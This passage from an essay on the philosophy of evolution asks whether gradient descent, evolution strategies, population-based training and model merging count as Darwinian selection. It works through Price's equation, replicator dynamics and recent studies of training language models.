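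The first condition is hard to meet because nothing in the example is random. A common version of the method, stochastic gradient descent, calculates each step from a few randomly chosen training examples. This makes the steps irregular, but on average they still go in the direction that reduces the error. In the lock, feedback determines which wheels stop, while the others turn to random letters. A lock that worked like gradient descent would turn each wheel toward its correct letter. Whether training is cumulative selection therefore depends on how much bias the word "randomly" allows in the first condition.

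Allowing a strong bias would also make it hard to exclude cases that nobody wants to count as selection. Textbooks often compare gradient descent to a ball rolling downhill, one of the cases Hull wanted to exclude. If a ball rolls through thick syrup into a hollow while someone jostles it, its position varies irregularly, and it moves more slowly where the slope is gentle. The ball seems to meet the conditions about as well as stochastic gradient descent does.

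### A population that the weights could stand for

The strongest case for the other side gives the weights a different role. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, rejects the common view that evolution is a kind of search that does without gradients. He points out that the mathematics of continuously varying traits has long used them. An equation that Russell Lande published in the 1970s, for example, gives the effect of selection as

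change in average traits = G × gradient of the logarithm of average fitness

where G represents the heritable variation in the population. A varied population moves uphill in fitness, and the more it varies, the faster it moves. Its variance therefore plays the part of a learning rate.

To apply this to the two-weight unit, imagine a large population of such units whose weights are scattered around (0.2, 0.4) with a variance of 0.1, and suppose that the logarithm of a unit's fitness is minus half the square of its error. Multiplying the variance by the gradient of log fitness at the center of the population gives a shift of (0.1, 0.2), which is exactly the weight update. This shift is only an approximation, because the slope varies among the population's members. The true average of such a broad population would move only two thirds as far. With a tenth of the variance, and a learning rate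 to match, the average would move about 95 percent as far as the weight update.

Grimmer builds his theory from an old dispute between two founders of population genetics. Ronald Fisher thought of evolution mainly as selection in a large population, where chance events average out. Sewall Wright emphasized small groups whose traits drift at random. Grimmer proves that the two pictures are equivalent if reproduction is asexual. One can divide Fisher's predictable population into Wright's drifting groups in almost any way, because no genes pass between groups, but the random movement of each group must have the right size:

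variance of drift = variance of mutation − change in the group's own variance

This is the main part of the formula, and the remaining terms are small. If the learning rate stays constant, so does the group's variance, and drift must be as large as mutation. Gradient descent with this much random noise added then faithfully simulates one group in an evolving population. The same is true of several more advanced training methods.

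This avoids the objection that successive sets of weights are a population of one. Each set now stands for the average of a group whose members vary, reproduce and differ in fitness, and those members can meet every clause of the 2001 definition. Grimmer adds that evolution does not depend on what the evolving individuals are made of, so it should not matter that neural networks have no DNA.

But an ordinary training run contains none of these individuals. The computer stores one set of weights and makes no varied copies of it. A demographer can likewise predict the average height of a future population from a few numbers, with no people in the calculation. Grimmer's claim is about simulation, and it can be true even if the update copies nothing. As with the urn and the two numbers that described the rat, identical predictions do not show that a population exists.

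The proof also does not apply to ordinary training as it stands. Grimmer's proof requires added noise, whose size is set by the rates of mutation and learning. The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from the choice of training examples, so there is no general reason for it to be that size. Adam is a widely used training method that keeps running averages of earlier gradients. Grimmer also had to change its momentum term, which carries past gradients into the present step, before Adam could count as a simulation of evolution.

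## Formal equivalence and training methods that copy networks

Grimmer compared gradient descent to an evolving population that the computer never stores. Other researchers have made similar comparisons with simpler mathematics, showing that the same equations describe evolution and learning. If the equations match, gradient descent may be selection whether or not it copies anything. Some training methods also keep several networks at once and copy some of them, which gives selection something more definite to act on.

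### One equation for bacteria, forecasters and coins

Suppose two types of bacteria each make up half of a population. In each round the first type leaves 1.2 cells for every cell it had, and the second leaves 0.8. The replicator equation gives each type's next share:

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

The average fitness is 1.0, so the shares become 0.6 and 0.4. In the next round the average is 1.04, because the fitter type is now more common, and that type's share rises to about 0.69. Taylor and Jonker introduced a continuous version in 1978, as *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) notes. In that version a type's share grows at a rate equal to its share times the amount by which its fitness exceeds the average.

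Price's equation gives the same answer. If each cell of the first type scores 1 and each cell of the second type scores 0, the average score is the first type's share. The covariance between score and fitness is 0.1. Daughter cells belong to their mother's type, so the second term is zero and the share rises by 0.1. Price's equation is the more general of the two because it also allows offspring to differ from their parents.

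Suppose you use multiplicative-weights learning to decide how much to trust two weather forecasters, starting with a weight of 0.5 for each. Each day you multiply a forecaster's weight by 1.2 if the forecast was right and by 0.8 if it was wrong, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. If only the first forecaster is right on the first day, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) compares this method, which favors options that have done well, to the replicator equation, which favors strategies with above-average payoffs.

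The numbers also fit a coin that lands heads either 60 or 40 percent of the time, with both possibilities equally likely at first. After one head, their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, treats this kind of Bayesian updating as the same calculation, with relative likelihood in place of fitness. The 60 percent hypothesis gave heads a probability of 0.6 when the average was 0.5, so its relative likelihood is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2.

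The connection with biology can be very close. In 2014 Chastain and colleagues argued that gene frequencies in a sexual population change according to the multiplicative weights algorithm, assuming weak selection and statistical independence between different genes. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, dropped both assumptions and still found an exact match for the frequency of each gene variant considered separately. But forecasters don't reproduce when you trust them more, and a coin's bias stays fixed while you update your beliefs about it.

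Ordinary gradient descent usually lacks this form because it adds to a weight instead of multiplying it. It can therefore raise a weight from zero, whereas a type of bacteria with no members stays at zero. The small network with two competing paths is an exception. If the gradient steps are very small, each path's strength grows in proportion to itself, and the paths' shares obey the replicator equation. The first path always has twice the second's growth rate because its input is twice as large. The network has the same two paths throughout, so a process can obey the equation without copying anything.

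### Random changes that follow the gradient

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, started from a procedure that looks much more like evolution. A program adds a small random number to every weight of a network. If the loss, a measure of the network's error, does not rise, the program keeps the change. If the loss rises, the program keeps the change with probability

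e^(−β × rise in loss)

where β sets how strictly it rejects harmful changes.

Suppose the loss rises by 1 for every unit that a single weight rises. With β at 1, the program proposes changes of +0.1 and −0.1 equally often. It keeps every decrease and about 90 percent of the increases. The weight therefore falls by about 0.005 per step on average, although each kept change is about twenty times as large. If the slope were twice as steep, the program would reject nearly twice as many increases, and the weight would fall nearly twice as fast.

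Whitelam and colleagues proved that in the limit of small mutations this holds for every weight in a network:

average change in a weight = −(β × σ² / 2) × slope of the loss

Here σ² is the variance of the random changes. The right-hand side is a gradient step with a learning rate of βσ²/2, and individual runs vary randomly around it. If the program never accepts a rise in loss, the average movement still follows the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

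The proof works for a network of any design, as long as the loss is a fixed function of the weights and the mutations are so small that the loss changes almost linearly over each one. To see how small, the researchers trained a network with 90 parameters to reproduce a sine curve. The average of 1,000 separate runs closely followed gradient descent, with some disagreement in the largest weights. For a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was almost the same network as gradient descent produced. The match failed when the mutations were much larger.

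The mutation procedure is a minimal case of selection. At each step, the program compares a network with its mutant and keeps one of them based on how they perform. Hull, Langman and Glenn could treat the mutant as an imperfect copy and the test as environmental interaction. On Godfrey-Smith's account, a population that never exceeds two is marginal because it has little variation at any one time.

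Gradient descent produces no mutants, so following the same average path does not make it a form of selection. Similarly, a machine that always prints 3.5 matches the average throw of a die without throwing one. The 1,000 runs are not an evolving population either, since they never compete or copy one another. Whitelam and colleagues point out that their result needs no population, because each run follows a noisy gradient path on its own.

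### From a population to a single set of weights

Frank's aim is much broader. He proposes one formula for natural selection, Bayesian updating, gradient descent and most other learning methods:

change in parameters = M × f + b + noise

The force, f, is how steeply performance rises with each parameter. The metric, M, determines how far a given force moves the parameters. The bias, b, covers other changes, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps. Frank derives the formula as follows:

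1. Price's equation divides the change in a population's average into a covariance term and a second term for changes within types.
2. The covariance equals the slope of fitness against the trait times the variance of the trait. For the two types of bacteria, the slope is 0.4 and the variance is 0.25, which gives the familiar 0.1.
3. The second term becomes the bias, and Frank adds noise.
4. The population then shrinks around its average until only one set of parameters remains. The slope becomes a gradient, and some other quantity replaces the variance.

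In plain gradient descent, that other quantity is the learning rate. Newton's method, which takes longer steps where the slope changes slowly, uses a measure of curvature instead. Adam adjusts the metric as it goes and adds momentum to the bias. The formula is useful for comparing methods like these, but Frank calls it "simply a notational partition of change" and says it is not an empirical hypothesis.

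The last step of the derivation removes the population. As a real population converges on its average, its variance falls to zero and selection can no longer change it. Gradient descent keeps changing the weights because an engineer has chosen a learning rate. Price's equation put the two-weight unit's gradient step entirely in the second term, along with Lamarckian change. Frank's formula puts the same step under force and metric, along with natural selection. Both divisions are consistent, so the mathematics cannot determine whether the step was selection.

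Frank argues that the frequencies of different types add nothing once we know the force, metric and bias. That is true for calculating one step, but over several steps it matters whether the metric comes from a population, because selection uses up variation, while a learning rate stays the same unless someone changes it. In the example with bacteria, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.24 and then to about 0.21, and approaches zero as the first type takes over. Frank describes this loss in living populations, where mutation may take a long time to restore the variation.

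### Behavior that varies with reward

Matthias Borgstede and his colleagues extended Price's equation to operant behavior. The law of effect is the old principle that animals repeat actions that have had good results. Their covariance-based version can be written as

change in average behavior = β × Cov(behavior, reward) + other changes

where β now measures how strongly the reward predicts the animal's evolutionary fitness. Suppose a rat presses a lever 10 times in one minute and gets one pellet, then presses 20 times in another minute and gets three. The covariance is 5. If β is 0.4 and nothing else changes, the average should rise from 15 presses a minute to 17. If the pellets had arrived regardless of pressing, the covariance would have been about zero, and the food would not have counted as selecting the presses.

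Borgstede and Anselme (2024) use this framework to separate operant selection from other sources of behavior change. It lets researchers work with overall rates of behavior and reward without assuming, as McDowell does, a hidden population of reproducing behaviors. Its population consists of stretches of the same animal's behavior.

Expressing the law of effect with Price's equation could make the law true by definition. *Selection by consequences, behavioral evolution, and the price equation* describes the equation as "not a theory, but a derived identity", while arguing that it could restate or even replace the law. In Borgstede's version, the term for other changes can include any change the covariance does not account for. An experiment can still test whether the covariance predicts most of the change, but a good prediction would not show that one press is a copy of another.

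Hull and his co-authors would therefore still need an account of replication, while Baum could be satisfied with recurrence. The same definition would also cover some forms of gradient descent. A common rule for training on rewards changes each weight according to the covariance between the reward and how much raising the weight would increase the probability of the chosen output. If that covariance is enough for operant selection, a network trained by this rule also undergoes operant selection.

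### Is the equation all that matters?

Someone could reply that these objections are about details a general theory should ignore. The argument might go:

1. A general account of selection should not depend on what a process is made of.
2. Once we ignore the materials, what remains is the mathematical pattern of change.
3. Gradient descent and natural selection share this pattern.
4. So gradient descent is selection.

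Physicists similarly class both sound and ripples on a pond as waves because similar equations describe them, although one travels through air and the other through water. Researchers can also use shared equations to carry results from one field to another. *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (2016) makes this case against Frank's earlier view that Bayesian formulations add little to evolutionary theory. It points out that results about evolution correspond to known results in statistics, machine learning and control theory.

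The second premise is the weak point, because whether a process copies anything and how many individuals exist at once are not facts about materials. Bacteria, RNA strands and computer files can all multiply, and a program can also change one file repeatedly without copying it. A theory can therefore ignore the difference between DNA and silicon and still distinguish multiplication from repeated changes to a single individual.

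The argument would also make the ball rolling downhill count as selection again. Whitelam and colleagues adapted their proof from physics, where the same mathematics describes a particle drifting through a fluid under an outside force. If sharing the equation were enough, the particle would undergo selection too. A defender could accept this and use "selection" for the whole family of processes, but we would then need another word for the kind that Darwin discovered, in which some individuals leave more descendants than others.

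### Networks that replace other networks

Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, copies some networks more than others. Several networks learn at the same time, each by gradient descent. Every so often, the program replaces weak networks with copies of strong ones and slightly changes the copies' hyperparameters (the settings that control training, such as the learning rate). In the original version, the program might multiply a setting by 0.8 or 1.2.

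In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. They trained eight learners at once and compared them at equal amounts of computing time. If a learner in the bottom quarter trailed the best one by more than a set threshold, the program randomly changed some of that learner's settings. If it trailed by more than a larger threshold, the program replaced its weights with those of a better learner, mixed the two learners' settings and then mutated them.

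For comparison, the researchers trained eight other learners separately with the same amount of computation. One test used logic puzzles and a model with about 4 billion weights, but training changed only a small set of weights added to the model. The researchers ran the test once with carefully tuned initial settings and once with poor ones. They also tried copying without mutation. The table gives the average percentage of test puzzles that the eight learners solved late in training.

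| Method | Tuned settings | Poor settings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learners | 75.40 | 40.87 |
| Copying without mutation | 77.73 | 70.07 |
| Copying with mutation | 77.59 | 76.40 |

With poor settings, the separate learners improved at first and then got much worse. Copying alone added about 29 points, and mutation added another 6. With tuned settings, copying added about 2 points and mutation made almost no difference. Mutation is therefore most useful when there is a better setting to find, as we would expect if this is selection.

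The population's learners benefited both from better settings and from receiving weights that others had already trained. On a different set of tasks, Xu and colleagues combined the population's final settings into one typical configuration and used it to train eight new learners from the beginning. These did better than learners with the original settings but worse than the population.

This fits the 2001 definition. Each network is an interactor, its weights and settings are replicators, and the validation puzzles are part of its environment. When the program copies one network over another, the copied network has two successors and the overwritten one has none. The program can also copy an earlier saved version of a network, much as a seed can sprout long after its parent plant has died.

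Inheritance among the networks is partly Lamarckian, because the copied weights include all the changes made by gradient descent. Matthen would object to this directed variation. The random changes in settings fit his view better, though not perfectly, because the program mutates the settings only of networks that are doing badly. Success therefore affects how faithfully the settings persist. B cells show a similar pattern when they stop mutating during a burst of successful division.

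On Godfrey-Smith's scale, fidelity is high because the program copies weights exactly, and competition is high because there are only eight places. Intrinsic character is lower than it could be because luck affects the scores on a small validation set. The main limitation is variation, since eight networks are a small population and every replacement makes them more alike. Xu and colleagues replaced networks less readily than earlier versions of the method did, to preserve diversity. The networks are a real Darwinian population but fall well short of a paradigm case. Gradient descent still makes most of the changes to the weights between rounds of copying.

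### Copies that leave no descendants

In the 1960s Ingo Rechenberg developed an optimization method in which a program compares a parent with one mutated offspring and keeps the better of the two. The name he used, evolution strategies, now usually refers to a different procedure. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied it to all the weights of large language models. Each round works like this:

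1. The program makes 30 copies of the network and adds small random numbers to all the weights of each.
2. It scores every copy on the task.
3. It expresses each score as a distance above or below the average, measured in standard deviations.
4. It multiplies each copy's random changes by that number, averages the results and adds a small multiple of the average to the original weights.
5. It discards the copies and begins again from the updated network.

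The four altered copies of the two-weight unit had outputs of 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7, and the target was 2. If each copy is scored by how close its output is to the target, the standardized scores are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Merging the four changes, weighted by these scores, raises the second weight exactly twice as much as the first. With a suitable step size, the new weights are (0.3, 0.6), the same as after the gradient step. Keeping only the best copy would have given (0.3, 0.5).

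None of the four copies had a second weight above 0.5, so the merged unit's second weight lies outside the range of its supposed parents. This happens because the program moves away from bad copies as well as toward good ones, and the worst copy influences the result as much as the best. In ordinary selection, an unsuccessful variant may leave no offspring, but it does not push the next generation toward the opposite traits.

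Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on Countdown, a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Across seven models, the method raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods. With evolution strategies, a model with 3 billion weights went from 10.0 percent to 60.5 percent, while its best result with PPO or GRPO was 32.5 percent. The researchers used the same settings for every evolution strategies run but tuned them separately for each model trained by reinforcement learning.

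The advantage may come with forgetting. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found the method competitive with GRPO on new tasks, but the models progressively lost earlier skills. Their weights also drifted about 1,000 times as far as under GRPO for the same number of updates. The forgetting test tracked only one earlier ability during training on Countdown, so it does not show how widespread the losses are.

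The number of copies needed varies. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared populations of 8 to 64. A model with half a billion weights eventually got worse with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. For larger models, the choice between 16, 32 and 64 mattered much less. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, got improvements with only two copies by leaving out the step that standardizes the scores. Two copies offer very little variation to select from, but they can be enough to estimate which way to change the weights.

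### Improvement when every copy is worse

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found stronger evidence that the method does not work by finding good variants. They trained language models on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 copies per round. Partway through training, almost every copy did worse than the network it came from, yet that network kept improving. The same happened with a much smaller network trained to recognize handwritten digits.

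A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose a network scores 100, and changing it by an amount s gives a score of

100 + s − 10 × s²

A copy with s = 1 scores 91 and one with s = −1 scores 89. Both are worse than the original, but the difference between them shows that positive changes are better. A copy with a small change, s = 0.05, scores 100.025. In a network with billions of weights, nearly all random changes of a given kind have almost the same total size, so they do similar amounts of damage, and the remaining differences in score carry information about direction.

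Merging also reduces noise. In Dailey and colleagues' mathematical model, averaging 30 copies leaves the useful part of the update unchanged and shrinks the random part by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. The researchers also tried using only the changes from the best of the 30 copies, scaled down to the size of a normal update. This improved the network, but significantly less than merging did. When they made the random changes small enough for some copies to beat the original, training made less progress.

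These results make it hard to count the modern method as selection under the 2001 definition. The program copies the network, the copies vary, and they interact with an environment. But the interaction does not make some copies replicate more than others, because none of them replicates and the program makes every copy in the next round from the merged network.

The 30 copies are at most a marginal Darwinian population. Their results determine how the program changes the original network, but the merged network does not descend from them. One could argue that all 30 are joint parents, as Dennett said of the utterances from which a child learns a word, but they would be strange parents, since about half of them contribute the reverse of their own changes. Godfrey-Smith also requires parents and offspring to resemble each other, and the merged network resembles the original mainly because the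 program has changed the original only slightly.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) that the merged update converges to the gradient as networks get larger, if the random changes shrink quickly enough. This supports treating the update as an estimate of the gradient. They also developed EGGROLL, a faster version of the method that builds each random change from much smaller tables of numbers, and used it to train a language model from scratch with as many as 1,048,576 copies per update. The model scored 3.40 bits per byte at predicting text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a model trained by ordinary gradient descent. The two models had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

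In practice, the match with the gradient is inexact. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) shows that EGGROLL's average update follows a filtered version of the gradient, which can push a network away from a local optimum. A method can therefore differ from gradient descent without being any closer to selection.

### Breeding networks by averaging

Other methods merge networks and also choose which ones survive. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025) starts with several expert models and repeatedly combines their weights, adds random mutations and keeps the better results. The networks have parents, mutations occur whether or not they would help, and performance determines which networks survive to produce others. Both accounts can treat this as selection. It is closer than population-based training to what Matthen wanted, because it does not rely on gradient steps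 to supply each new variant.

Averaging raises the old problem of blending inheritance, which soon leaves little variation for selection to act on. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that populations of merging models stagnate as their members grow alike, and uses population genetics to study how to prevent this. Possible remedies include adding real data in each generation and controlling which models merge. Population-based training avoids blending by copying a complete set of weights, but each copy overwrites another network's weights, so this method also needs new variation.
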